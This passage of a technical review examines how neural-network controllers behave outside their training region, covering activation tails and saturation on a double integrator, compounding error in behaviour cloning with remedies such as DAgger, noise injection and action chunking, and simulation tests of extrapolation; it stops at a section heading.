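Straight-line extrapolation sometimes gives a controller the right behavior outside its training region. In the one-dimensional example, both controllers used $u=-2x$ on $[-1,1]$. A ReLU network that keeps the same slope beyond 1 outputs increasingly negative actions, which the actuator clips at $-2$. This is the holding controller, the better of the two. The releasing controller would require an abrupt change in slope at the edge of the data, and experiments by Xu and colleagues suggest that ordinary training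 seldom produces one there.

### Flat tails, sloping tails and normalisation

The tanh curve levels off at $-1$ and $1$. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda, 2020) proves that a tanh network of any fixed size approaches a constant along every ray. The constant can differ between directions, and it need not match the output at the edge of the data. Rocha and colleagues trained a network of sigmoid units, whose curve is a shifted and rescaled tanh, on $x^2$ between $-3$ and $3$. The function equals 9 at both edges, but the network's output kept rising beyond them and levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, because some units were still far from saturation where the data ended.

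GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in the transformer networks behind language models. A single GELU unit is nearly linear for large positive inputs and nearly zero for large negative ones. When Rocha and colleagues trained a GELU network on the same function, its output grew without limit on both sides. Of its 64 hidden units, 34 had positive input weights and were active far to the right, while 30 had negative weights and were active far to the left. The far slopes were $5.50$ and $-5.93$. Across 15 networks of different widths and starting weights, 14 diverged on both sides. The exception fit the function poorly, and its input weights had all ended up positive.

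This agrees with the theory. Ziyin and colleagues note that their proof for ReLU extends to any continuous activation that approaches ReLU at large inputs. The proof allows the final slope to be zero, but the GELU measurements indicate that in practice it usually isn't. A network whose output settles into a straight line, sloped or flat, cannot repeat a pattern there, so if it receives a pendulum's angle as an unbounded number, it cannot treat every full turn alike. Ziyin and colleagues propose an activation with a periodic term, $x+\sin^2 x$, for such cases.

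Layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard mean and spread, changes how a ReLU network behaves far from its training data. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) studies infinitely wide networks trained to convergence. With even one layer normalisation anywhere in the network, the output, averaged over random starting weights, stays bounded at every input. Without any, some training sets make that average grow without limit. ReLU networks with two layers of 128 units behaved the same way in the paper's tests. The guarantee depends on the training process, because a network with layer normalisation can also have weights that fit the data equally well but give arbitrarily large outputs.

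Outputs also grow less often when the input has many dimensions. Rocha and colleagues cite findings by Kang and colleagues that the outputs of image and language networks tend towards a constant as inputs become less familiar, so they limit their claim of divergence to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation. Their own examples have a single input.

Some controllers choose from a short list of actions and turn the network's outputs into a probability for each. Hein and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the weights, a ReLU network of this kind gives one action a probability that tends to 1 as the state moves outward along almost any ray. A high probability far from the training data is therefore not evidence that the action is good.

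When a controller commands a force, actuator saturation limits the effect of unbounded growth in its output. Far from the target, the sign of the output matters most, especially where in the state space it changes.

### A mass on a rail

Zhang and colleagues examined this question on the double integrator, the standard model of a mass sliding without friction under a limited force. Its state is the position $p$ and velocity $v$, and the action is the acceleration $a$:

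$$\dot p = v,\qquad \dot v = a,\qquad |a|\le 5 .$$

The task is to bring the mass to rest at $p=0$. Full braking can stop the mass from any speed, and the actuator can then return it to $p=0$, so every state is recoverable and any failure is due to the controller.

The fastest solution always pushes at full strength, first towards the target and then against the motion, a pattern called bang-bang control. The only decision is when to switch. Full braking from speed $v$ takes a distance of $v^2/10$, so the switch should come when exactly that distance remains. The ideal boundary between pushing right and pushing left is therefore the curve

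$$10p = -\operatorname{sign}(v)\,v^2 .$$

A mass that starts at rest at $p=-10$ should brake from the midpoint, $p=-5$, where its speed is 7.1. If it starts at rest at $p=-40$, it should brake from $p=-20$, where its speed is 14.1. Quadrupling the distance doubles the speed, so the ideal boundary is unchanged when $p$ is multiplied by $\lambda^2$ and $v$ by $\lambda$.

A saturated tanh network has a different symmetry. Zhang and colleagues use networks in which every layer applies tanh to weighted sums, without biases (constant offsets). Write the state as $s=l\,d$, where $l$ is its size and $d$ its direction. The first-layer unit with weight vector $w_i$ then outputs

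$$\tanh(l\,w_i\!\cdot d)\;\longrightarrow\;\operatorname{sign}(w_i\!\cdot d)\qquad\text{as } l\to\infty .$$

Far from the origin, the later layers receive only a pattern of $+1$s and $-1$s. This pattern, and therefore the action, can change only across lines through the origin perpendicular to one of the $w_i$. The action is constant in each sector between these lines, so scaling $p$ and $v$ up by the same factor does not change it. The curved boundary changes under this scaling, so a saturated network cannot reproduce it.

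The action changes smoothly across each line. At a distance $x$ from the line, the unit responsible outputs $\tanh(\|w_i\|x)$, so the change occupies a strip that stays the same width however far out it runs. Not every line matters. A line's significance is defined as the total change in action across it, which can be at most 10 here. One small hand-built network has first-layer weights $(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(0,1)$. Crossing its first line changes the action from about $+4.8$ to $-4.7$, while crossing the second changes it by only 0.07, so the first line alone determines when the mass brakes.

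### What a straight boundary costs

The cost of a straight boundary is easy to calculate. The numbers in this calculation are an illustration and not data from the paper. Take the line through the origin that gives the ideal switch for a start at $p=-10$. It must pass through $(-5,\,7.07)$, so it is $v=-\sqrt2\,p$. A mass released at rest from $p=-40$ accelerates at 5, so $v^2=10(p+40)$, and it meets the line where

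$$2p^2=10(p+40),\qquad p=\frac{5-\sqrt{825}}{2}\approx-11.9 .$$

Its speed there is 16.8. Stopping takes $16.8^2/10\approx28$, but only 11.9 remains, so the mass passes the target and stops about 16 beyond it.

| Start (at rest) | Ideal switch | Speed there | Switch on the line | Speed there | First overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −5 | 7.1 | −5 | 7.1 | 0 |
| −20 | −10 | 10 | −7.8 | 11.0 | 4.4 |
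| −40 | −20 | 14.1 | −11.9 | 16.8 | 16.3 |
| −1,000 | −500 | 70.7 | −68.3 | 96.5 | 863 |

When the mass starts at a distance $P\ge10$, its first overshoot is $P+5-\sqrt{25+20P}$. This is always less than $P$, so each swing is smaller than the last and the mass eventually settles. It overshoots twice from 40 and thirteen times from 1,000. The straight boundary means the mass needs more time and room to settle, but the region of attraction is still the whole plane.

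A flatter line has the opposite fault. The line suited to a start at $-40$ is $v=-p/\sqrt2$. From $-10$, the mass reaches this line early, at $p=-7.3$, and then moves slowly along it towards the target. With perfectly sharp switching, it takes about 7.1 time units to get within 0.1 of the target, whereas the ideal law brings it to rest at the target in 2.8.

### The experiments with trained networks

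Zhang and colleagues trained networks with three fully connected layers of 32 units, using four standard reinforcement-learning algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO). Each test started at rest from $-10$, $-20$ or $-40$, and they mapped the action of the best-performing network over the plane. In every map, the boundary curved near the target and was essentially straight further out, and it was flatter for more distant starts. The calculation predicts this flattening, because a line tuned to a start at distance $P$ has slope $-\sqrt{20/P}$, which is $-1.41$, $-1$ and $-0.71$ for the three starts.

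The paper then reports tests of single networks from several distances. A DDPG network with a steep boundary did well from nearby but braked late from $-20$ and $-40$ and overshot noticeably. A PPO network with a flatter boundary was close to optimal from $-40$ but approached slowly from $-20$ and $-10$. The same trade-off appeared under both algorithms, which supports the paper's explanation that it comes from the form of the network rather than the training method.

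The weights of the DDPG network also support the proposed mechanism. One first-layer unit, with weights $(0.38, 0.31)$, had a significance of 9.15 out of 10. The measured boundary ran parallel to that unit's perpendicular line, 1.26 away from it. At that distance the unit outputs $\tanh(0.49\times1.26)\approx0.55$, the value at which the rest of the network gives zero action. In the PPO network, five weight vectors had similar directions and similar significance, so the boundary was a blurred fan in which the action changed in steps, and describing it as a straight line is a simplification.

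A network can still control well close to the target. Shamass (2026), in *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, trained SAC on a double integrator with $|a|\le1$, starting within 1 of the target at speeds up to 0.5. Over ten training runs, it took an average of 31.6 steps to reach the target, against 30.3 for a reference controller that used the ideal switching law. When the training rule was changed to push actions towards their limits, the network used nearly full force 99% of the time but reached the target in only 2% of tests. Saturated actions are easy to produce but hard to switch at the right moment.

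### Dead zones

Zhang and colleagues found a worse fault than overshoot in one failed network. In some sectors, which they call dead zones, position, velocity and action all had the same sign, so the network pushed a mass that was to the right of the target and moving right further right. Some test runs entered a dead zone and never came back.

A dead zone can lie entirely beyond the states a network was trained on. Consider this small network, again an illustration:

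$$a=5\tanh\!\big(-\tanh(p+v)+2\tanh(0.1p+0.2v)\big).$$

Near the target, the controller is close to $a=-4p-3v$, which pulls the mass back and damps its motion. Further out, both inner units saturate, and their contributions sum to $-1+2=+1$ wherever $p$ and $v$ are large and positive. A mass released at rest at $p=1$ returns to the target, but one released beyond about 5.5 keeps accelerating away. The unit with small weights has little effect near the target but dominates once the other unit has saturated. This controller would score reasonably well in training confined to $|p|\le1$.

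Whether a mass that enters a dead zone fails permanently depends on where the zone lies, although the paper states that such a failure is permanent. Under a constant outward push, velocity grows in proportion to time and position in proportion to time squared, so $v/p$ shrinks and the state turns towards the position axis. A dead zone that reaches that axis traps the state, as in the example. If a braking sector lies along the axis instead, the state eventually enters it. Suppose the outward push applies only between the lines $v=p$ and $v=3p$. A mass that enters at $p=10$ with speed 30 leaves the zone at about $p=34$, and full braking then stops it near $p=147$. The excursion is very large, but the mass can still return.

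Without biases, a tanh network's action at $-s$ is the negative of its action at $s$, so every dead zone on the right has a mirror image on the left. Every state of the double integrator is recoverable, so a fallback controller could rescue the mass at any point, provided there is room to stop.

### Is overshoot unavoidable?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that saturation makes overshoot unavoidable once the initial distance is large. They reach this conclusion for fixed-size networks without biases and for a two-dimensional state.

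Leaving out the biases doesn't matter much. In a tanh network, a first-layer bias shifts a line sideways by a fixed distance, which becomes negligible far away, and biases in later layers change the constant action within each sector. Far out, a ReLU network's raw output is affine on each of finitely many regions, so the boundaries where it changes sign are also straight, though a single weight vector no longer determines each one. A check on trained networks with biases and ReLU units found straight boundaries in a successful network and a failed one.

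The network's fixed size matters more. A larger network, or one with smaller first-layer weights, can follow the ideal curve further before it saturates. Some network is therefore accurate enough for any given finite range of starting distances, but no single network is accurate at every distance. *Noncompact uniform universal approximation* (van Nuland, 2023) determines exactly which functions tanh networks of unlimited size can match to any accuracy over the whole unbounded plane: sums of products of terms $\tanh(a_j\cdot x)$, and the limits of such sums. Far along the ideal curve, each of these terms is almost constant over a neighbourhood of any fixed size, while the ideal action jumps from $+5$ to $-5$. So no tanh network, however large, follows the curve everywhere, even if one ignores all errors within a fixed distance of it.

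An imperfect boundary need not cause overshoot, though. The mass can also brake too early. For a counterexample that meets all of the paper's assumptions, take

$$a=-5\tanh\!\big(50\tanh(0.4p)+500\tanh(0.02v)\big).$$

This network has two hidden units and no biases. At moderate speeds the second term is close to $10v$, so the action changes sign near $v=-5\tanh(0.4p)$. From far away, the mass accelerates to a speed of about 5, cruises, and slows down as it approaches the target. If it starts at rest, at any distance, it never crosses the target. To do so, the state would first have to cross the curve $v=-5.5\tanh(0.4p)$, where the controller always brakes harder than needed to follow the curve. The network's far boundary is straight, as the theory implies, but parallel to the position axis rather than slanted.

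From $p=-1{,}000$, this controller takes about 200 time units to get close to the target, compared with 28 for the ideal law. The slanted line $v=-\sqrt2\,p$, which overshoots thirteen times, takes more than 280. With saturation, a controller therefore can't have ideal timing at every distance, but it doesn't have to overshoot. The paper mentions limiting the speed as an existing remedy, with the objection that it sacrifices performance.

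The problem can be more severe in systems with more than two dimensions. With a third integrator, the action sets the rate at which acceleration changes. According to *$L_p$-stabilization of integrator chains subject to input saturation using Lyapunov-based homogeneous design* (2014), Fuller and later Sussmann and Yang proved that no clipped linear feedback stabilises a chain of three or more integrators from every starting state. A flat boundary through the origin only delays convergence with two integrators, but with three it can prevent the controller from stabilising the system.

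A suitable combination of saturating units avoids that failure, so saturation alone does not cause it. Sussmann, Sontag and Yang (1994), in *A general result on the stabilization of linear systems using bounded controls*, construct a controller with the form of a one-hidden-layer neural network for any linear system that ordinary feedback can stabilise and that has no exponentially growing motion of its own. The controller stabilises the system from every starting state. Laporte, Chaillet and Chitour (2015) note in *Global stabilization of classes of linear control systems* that two saturating units are enough for the double integrator, one acting on $v$ and the other on $p+v$. These results show that suitable weights can be chosen by mathematical analysis, but not whether training on nearby states would find them.

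### Putting the right curve into the inputs

If the network's tails don't match the task, an engineer can change the network's inputs. Xu and colleagues propose building the task's known nonlinearity into the inputs or the architecture, so that the network only has to learn a linear relation. For the double integrator, the extra input is $v|v|$. The ideal boundary, $10p+v|v|=0$, is then a straight line in the new inputs, so a single tanh unit can represent it at every distance.

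*Homogeneous Artificial Neural Network* (Polyakov, 2023) gives a more systematic method for functions with a known scaling symmetry. The network learns the function on a bounded set, and the symmetry extends it to the rest of the space. One of the paper's example scalings multiplies the first coordinate by $e^{2s}$ and the second by $e^{s}$, which is the symmetry of the ideal boundary. To apply the method here, one can measure the size of a state by $r=\sqrt{|p|}+|v|$ and give the network $p/r^2$ and $v/r$. The two ideal switching points from the earlier calculation, $(-5,\,7.07)$ and $(-20,\,14.1)$, then become the same input, with $v/r=0.76$, so a network that switches correctly at one does so at the other. The inputs are discontinuous at $p=v=0$, where $r$ is zero, so a practical controller would need a different rule very close to the target.

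Both methods require the engineer to know the right curve or symmetry in advance. Air resistance, for instance, would break this symmetry, since a fast mass would then stop in less than $v^2/10$. The modified network would still extend its learned switching rule to distances outside the training range, where the rule would no longer be correct. Clipping the inputs to the training range requires no such knowledge, and simulations have directly compared it with changes to the output layer.

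## How small errors carry a controller out of its training region

A controller trained by behaviour cloning is especially likely to leave its training region through its own errors, because expert demonstrations contain few examples of recovering from them. How much those errors harm performance depends on how long the task lasts and on whether the closed loop damps or amplifies them.

### One mistake and the rest of the run

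Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. In the states the expert visits, the learner chooses a different action from the expert with average probability $\varepsilon$ per step. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the learner's total cost can exceed the expert's by an amount that grows with the square of $T$.

Until its first mistake, the learner has taken exactly the expert's actions, so it is still among the expert's states. The probability that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$, the error rate at that step. After the mistake, training no longer says anything about what the learner will do, and at worst it pays the full cost for all remaining steps. Hence

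$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; \varepsilon T^2 .$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the bound is 10. A program that labels 100 unrelated photographs at the same error rate makes 0.1 mistakes on average.

The bound is attainable. If all the errors fall on the first step, the learner errs there with probability 0.1. If the system cannot recover, it then loses all 100 steps, so the expected loss is exactly 10 steps. If the errors are spread evenly, the expected loss is 4.9 steps, because about 90% of runs contain no mistake and the others lose about half their steps. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises this expected loss to 18.8 steps, nearly four times as much.

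### Asking the expert about the learner's states

Most systems allow some way to recover from an error, and a learner could learn it if its data included examples. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), a method for collecting such examples, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. In the first round, the expert performs the task and the learner trains on the recording. Then the learner takes control, and the expert supplies the action it would have chosen in each state the learner reaches. The learner retrains on these pairs and all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. In early rounds the expert may take some of the actions itself, because a poor controller spends much of its time in states that a better one would never reach.

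The resulting bound on the extra cost is $uT\varepsilon$ plus a constant, where $\varepsilon$ is now an error rate on states that the learners themselves visited, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. The bound comes from comparing runs in which the learner controls the first $t$ steps and the expert controls the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes one action, which adds at most $u$ to the total cost, and only if the learner and the expert disagree. Moving it from the start of the run to the end takes $T$ such changes, which together add at most $uT\varepsilon$.

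If the expert can always undo a mistake at a cost of 3, the 10 in the example becomes 0.3 plus the constant. If a mistake is irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic in $T$ again. The new $\varepsilon$ may also be larger than the old one, because the same network has to fit a wider variety of states. The proof also requires a strongly convex training loss, and a neural network's loss is not strongly convex.

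Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, with a linear controller that steered from the screen image. When they trained the controller only on a human's laps, adding more laps did not make it fall off the track less often, because the laps were all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the controller never fell after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In a Super Mario game, the cloned controller often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its data never showed what to do right beside one. DAgger's later rounds added examples from those positions.

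The method needs an expert to stay available, and it lets a flawed controller run the machine. Wang and Kantor (2026) object in *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* that gathering data where a policy fails puts the robot in unsafe conditions.

Interaction may not always be necessary. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies cloning with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner for giving the expert's action a low probability. For a deterministic expert and a learner that uses one policy at every step, the paper proves that the number of demonstrations needed for a given total cost grows only linearly with $T$, which matches DAgger. The proof bounds the probability that a run departs from the expert's at any point. The older bound adds up errors step by step, so it counts the same run many times when errors cluster in a few runs. In tests on a simulated walking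 robot, performance relative to the expert did not worsen as the task grew from 50 to 500 steps.

This kind of argument works best when the learner can match the expert's action exactly, as it can with a short list of buttons but generally can't with a steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, consider functions on an interval with slope at most 1. From $n$ samples, a learner can get within about $1/n$ of such a function, but in the worst case it almost never matches the function exactly. So with continuous actions, nearly every step contains a small error, and the outcome depends on whether those errors fade or grow.

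### Stable systems, stable experts and unstable learners

Suppose each step multiplies the current deviation from the expert's path by $r$ and adds a fresh error of 0.001.

| Factor $r$ | Deviation after 20 steps | Deviation after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| 1.05 | 0.033 | 2.6 |
| 1.1 | 0.057 | 138 |

The factor by which deviations shrink or grow can change at the edge of the training region. The releasing controller from the opening example shrinks deviations when $|x|<1$ and enlarges them when $|x|>1$.

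One might hope that a stable system and a stable expert guarantee a factor below 1. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that they do not, even under a strong definition of stability. Take any two runs of a system, with states $x_t$ and $x'_t$ and actions $u_t$ and $u'_t$. The definition requires constants $C\ge1$ and $\rho<1$ such that

$$\|x_{t+1}-x'_{t+1}\| \le C\rho^{t}\|x_1-x'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{\,t-k}\|u_k-u'_k\| .$$

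The theorem assumes that the effects of changing the starting state or the actions decay exponentially, both without feedback ("open loop") and under the expert's control. The expert is deterministic and smooth, with a bounded Lipschitz constant. The learner is given only the expert's runs, not the dynamics. It must return a smooth controller that depends only on the current state, although it may add noise of the same kind in every state.

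Under these conditions, there are families of problems in which a learner can reduce its error on the expert's states to some $\varepsilon_n$, which shrinks as the number $n$ of demonstrations grows. But every learner of this type has, on at least one problem in the family, a closed-loop error of order $1.05^T\varepsilon_n$ over $T$ steps, up to a ceiling set by the controller's smoothness. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. The result doesn't depend on the training algorithm, so it also covers offline reinforcement learning, which learns only from recorded data.

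The core of the proof is a pair of systems in the plane. With one choice of its parameter, they are

$$x_{t+1}=\begin{bmatrix}1.5&0.75\\-0.75&0\end{bmatrix}x_t+u_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_{t+1}=\begin{bmatrix}-0.875&0.75\\0&0\end{bmatrix}x_t+u_t .$$

Both systems settle to zero without control. Each has its own expert, but the relevant demonstrations all have a first coordinate of zero, where both experts set the first action component to $-0.75$ times the second coordinate. A linear learner that copies this must still choose its response to the first coordinate, a number $a$. Each step then multiplies the first coordinate by $1.5+a$ in the first system and by $a-0.875$ in the second. The first system is stable only for $a$ between $-2.5$ and $-0.5$, and the second only for $a$ between $-0.125$ and $1.875$.

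No value of $a$ works for both systems, and the demonstrations don't show which one the learner is in. The best compromise, $a=-0.3125$, enlarges deviations by 19% per step in both systems, or about thirtyfold in 20 steps. Applying no control would have been stable, because the first system then corrects its first coordinate through the second, but copying the expert cancels that link. In the full construction, other runs start in a region where the expert follows a curved function that the learner can only approximate, and the approximation error causes the first small deviation.

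Razin and colleagues studied the same underdetermination, but its consequences here are worse. If the open-loop system may be unstable, the growth becomes $2^T$, and no learner can avoid it, even by using memory or randomising its actions. The proof requires a state with many components, at least 43 for a task of 100 steps.

Both theorems concern deliberately constructed worst cases, and the walking-robot results of Foster and colleagues show that ordinary tasks can be much easier. Still, the constructed example behaved as predicted in simulation. As training went on, the cloned controller's error on held-out expert data fell, but its closed-loop performance worsened. Random actions eventually outperformed all the learned policies, because the open-loop system is stable.

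### What a stable learned loop guarantees

If the learner's own closed loop satisfies the stability definition, errors cannot compound. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most

$$\frac{C}{1-\rho}\,(2+L)$$

times the learner's total error on the expert's states, where $L$ is the learned controller's Lipschitz constant and the cost at each step has a Lipschitz constant of 1. For $C=1$, $\rho=0.9$ and $L=2$ the factor is 40, however long the task. (The total error is a sum over steps, so the extra cost can still grow linearly with $T$.)

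The condition applies to the system running under the learned controller, and it may not hold even if the system is stable under the expert. An engineer who knows the dynamics can restrict the search to controllers that stabilise the system. Without that knowledge, the engineer has to change the training data or how the controller runs.

### Noise in the demonstrations

One small push along the first coordinate would distinguish the two systems, because the experts' responses there are $-1.5$ and $0.875$. Engineers can create such pushes by adding noise to the expert's actions during data collection. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) traces this practice to DART, a 2017 method.

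Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved a guarantee for a simple form of noise injection. Half of the demonstrations are clean. In the other half, the machine executes the expert's command plus random noise, but the recording contains only the expert's command. If the expert's closed loop is stable, and the dynamics, expert and learner are all smooth enough, the squared deviation summed over the run is at most of order $T/\sigma^2$ times the squared imitation error on this mixture, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. The bound holds even if the system is unstable in open loop. It is consistent with the $2^T$ result, which assumes that all the data come from the undisturbed expert.

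The noise added to the expert's actions need not reach every state. The learner's errors also enter the system through actions, so the noise produces the most data in the directions where those errors grow fastest. From this data, the learner can learn how the expert's action changes near the expert's path. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) cites a similar earlier result, in which a learner that matches the expert's higher derivatives as well as its actions keeps its error small if the expert's control loop is stable.

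Noisy runs drift from the expert's normal path, so a learner trained only on them can keep an error that depends on the noise level, no matter how well it fits the data. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, training on the noisy actions was catastrophic, while training on clean labels from equally noisy runs improved performance. The full method did about as well as DAgger and DART without running the learner to collect data.

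The proof assumes that the expert is deterministic and reacts only to the current state, which is rarely true of people. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) warns that when an expert's actions depend on the past, noise can obscure the intention behind them. The noise level is also hard to choose, since too much noise spoils a delicate task. Wang and Kantor estimate it from the spread of the learner's predicted actions and the learner's error relative to recorded runs. Their method matched the best noise level found in hindsight, without trying a range of levels.

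### Several actions at once

Many robot policies predict a sequence of actions, called a chunk, and execute several of them before observing the state again. Giving up feedback this way helps here, though control engineers usually distrust it, because feedback from a flawed controller made the pair of systems unstable. During a chunk, the open-loop dynamics shrink the deviation before the learner can respond to it.

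Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove this under three conditions. The open-loop system must be stable in the sense defined above, and the chunk must exceed a length that grows only logarithmically with the system's constants. The learner's actions must also stabilise some model of the system, though the model need not be accurate. The squared deviation over the whole run is then at most a constant, independent of $T$, times the squared imitation error. The guarantee does not cover predicting a long chunk but replanning at every step.

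Their simulation results are consistent with this. In a task where a robot arm hangs up a tool, executing somewhat longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while predicting longer ones had only a slight effect. Chunking failed badly on HalfCheetah, which is unstable in open loop. They argue that robot arms usually meet the stability condition because a fast low-level controller tracks each commanded hand position.

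Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested that condition on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. He added an error of typical size to one action, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and fitted a growth rate to the deviation over 24 steps. A state counted as stable if the fitted rate implied that the deviation at least halved over those steps, and as unstable if it implied that the deviation at least doubled. Depending on the task and the source of the states, 0% to 5.5% of states were stable and 3% to 31% were unstable. The rest met neither threshold. Over the first 8 steps alone, 40% to 85% were unstable, because deviations tended to jump early and then level off.

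The early jump fits the theorem, whose constant $C$ allows some initial growth. The lack of later decay fits it less well, although 24 steps may be too few to show a slow decay. Chunking may therefore help robot arms partly for other reasons. One possible reason is that a chunk can reproduce a demonstrator's habits that depend on the past, but *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that this explains only part of the benefit.

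Goyal also let the policies replan at every step after the error. This often stopped the deviation from growing but rarely made it shrink. Only 3 to 88 states per task counted as stable, while hundreds did not. Most of these policies had trained on ordinary demonstrations, with no examples of recovery. Goyal suggests also training them on disturbed states, but did not test whether this would increase the number of stable states.

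## Simulation tests that start controllers outside their training range

Error bounds describe what can go wrong outside a controller's training region, while simulation tests can show what a particular controller does there. An experimenter stops the controller's training, starts it from states that training never used, and counts how often it succeeds. Simulation makes it practical to repeat such tests thousands of times. Some controllers fail just outside their training range, while others work over a much wider range than the one they were trained on.

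### A copied controller that failed

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the system to plan several steps ahead before every action. It works well but needs a lot of computation at every step, so engineers often train a network to copy it. In *Modelling Controllers for Cyber Physical Systems Using Neural Networks*, Vijayasri Mohan Kumar (2022) trained such a network for a simulated bicycle robot with four state variables. The robot's position and velocity ranged from −2 to 2, and its heading and steering variables from −1 to 1. The network had two hidden layers of 512 units and learned by behaviour cloning on 400,000 data points from 1,600 MPC runs.

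The network followed MPC almost perfectly from starts inside the bounds but did poorly from starts outside them. Doubling the data to 800,000 points made the match inside the bounds essentially exact, but trajectories that started outside still diverged. More runs from the same bounds mostly repeat the same states, so they do little to determine what the network does elsewhere.

Vijayasri Mohan Kumar then added Gaussian noise to the states in the data. A network trained on 800,000 perturbed points oscillated around the target without settling, and one trained on 1.4 million did not converge either. The description suggests that the noise changed the recorded states but not the actions. If so, the method differs from the noise injection that Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues analysed, in which the expert responds to each disturbed state. Moving a recorded state without changing its action teaches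 the network that the deviation needs no correction. In a linear controller, noise as large as the natural spread of the states would halve the learned feedback gain.

DAgger did solve the problem. It began with 40,000 training examples and added 8,000 in each of ten rounds, for a total of 120,000, less than a third of what the first cloned network used. The final network followed MPC well from starts inside and outside the bounds. The average action error rose at first, which the paper attributes to mistakes that carried the network into unseen states, then fell below its initial value. MPC labelled those states too, so the training region probably grew past the original bounds, and the success was not purely extrapolation. Still, it shows that some starts outside the bounds were recoverable, so the cloned networks' failures there were at least partly due to what they had learned. The paper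 presents these results as plotted trajectories without a failure rate, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often.

### A flock that spread out

In *Learning Distributed Controllers for V-Formation*, Roy, Smolka and colleagues (2020) also trained a network to copy MPC, with a better result. The task is to bring seven simulated agents into a V. Every agent runs the same network, which takes the relative positions and the velocities of nearby agents as input and outputs an acceleration. In the original training runs, each position coordinate started between 0 and 5 and each velocity component between 0.25 and 0.75.

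The researchers then widened these ranges without retraining the network and ran 10,000 tests in each setting. A run with seven agents counted as a success if, after 50 steps, the penalty for blocked views, mismatched velocities and lost lift was at most 0.001. They also tested flocks of 15, with proportionally more time and a looser threshold, although the network had trained only on flocks of seven.

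| Starting positions | Starting velocities | Size of range per agent (training = 1) | Success, 7 agents | Success, 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 1 | 95.2% | 84.3% |
| 0 to 6 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.9 | 94.3% | 82.2% |
| 0 to 8 | 0.35 to 0.95 | 3.7 | 91.8% | 78.3% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 10.2 | 87.6% | 75.5% |

The paper describes the fall from the first row to the last as roughly 10%, but it is 7.5 percentage points for seven agents and 8.8 for fifteen. The seven-agent flock failed 2.6 times as often in the last row as in the first.

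Roy and colleagues reason that about a tenth of the runs in the widest setting still started inside the training range. That is true of a single agent, but a flock starts inside the range only if all its members do. For seven agents the fraction is $1/10.24^7$, or about one in 12 million. Since the network reads only relative positions, a fairer test is whether the flock fits into any square of side 5 and has familiar velocities. That happens about once in 184,000 flocks. Practically every one of the 10,000 runs therefore began outside the training range, so the result is better evidence of extrapolation than the paper says. (It is also less dramatic than these fractions suggest, because one agent slightly out of place is enough to put a flock outside.)

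Two features of the setup probably helped. All velocity components were positive in both training and the tests, so no flock started with agents flying in opposite directions. The network was also retrained on states from its own failed runs. After each round of training, it was tested 10,000 times from the training range, and MPC flew from each of the first 35 states of every failed run to produce new examples. This raised success in the training range from 90.1% to 95.2%. As with DAgger, the added states were ones that the learner's mistakes had led to. The wider tests did not include a network without this retraining, so its effect on extrapolation is unknown. The paper also gives no success rate for MPC in the wider settings, and some of the extra failures may be flocks that no controller could gather in 50 steps.

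### Two agents after a shock

A reference solution for every test start would remove that ambiguity, and Onken, Nurbekyan and colleagues (2021) computed one in *A Neural Network Approach for High-Dimensional Optimal Control*. In their test problem, two agents must pass through a gap between two hills and reach targets on the other side without colliding. The state is the agents' four position coordinates, and the action sets their velocities. The researchers drew training starts from a Gaussian centred on a standard start, with a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate.

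One experiment suddenly displaced both agents a tenth of the way through a run. After a small shock, the network's path was about as good as the reference solution's. After a larger shock that took the state outside the training region, the agents still reached their targets, but at about twice the reference cost. The network sent them through the gap one after the other as usual, while the reference solution took one of them around a hill.

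A larger experiment used 1,000 random starts at each of ten distances from the standard start, from 0.5 to 5. The network was close to optimal up to a distance of 2 and got steadily worse beyond it. Onken and colleagues describe this limit as two standard deviations, but in four dimensions about 41% of the training starts were further away than that. About 6% were further than 3, 0.3% were further than 4, and only one in 20,000 was further than 5. The controller therefore began to lose quality well inside its training region, where examples were becoming less common. Only the starts at the largest distances were states that it had hardly ever seen.

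The authors attribute the network's robustness to training on a whole distribution of starts. The network's form probably also helps. It estimates the cost still to come, and the action is the negative slope of that estimate. The estimate includes a quadratic term that cannot curve downwards, plus a neural network whose slope is bounded. Far from the training data, the action is therefore a linear pull that never points outwards, plus a correction of limited size. A general-purpose network trained on the same starts would have no such guarantee.

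### A car started outside its computed set

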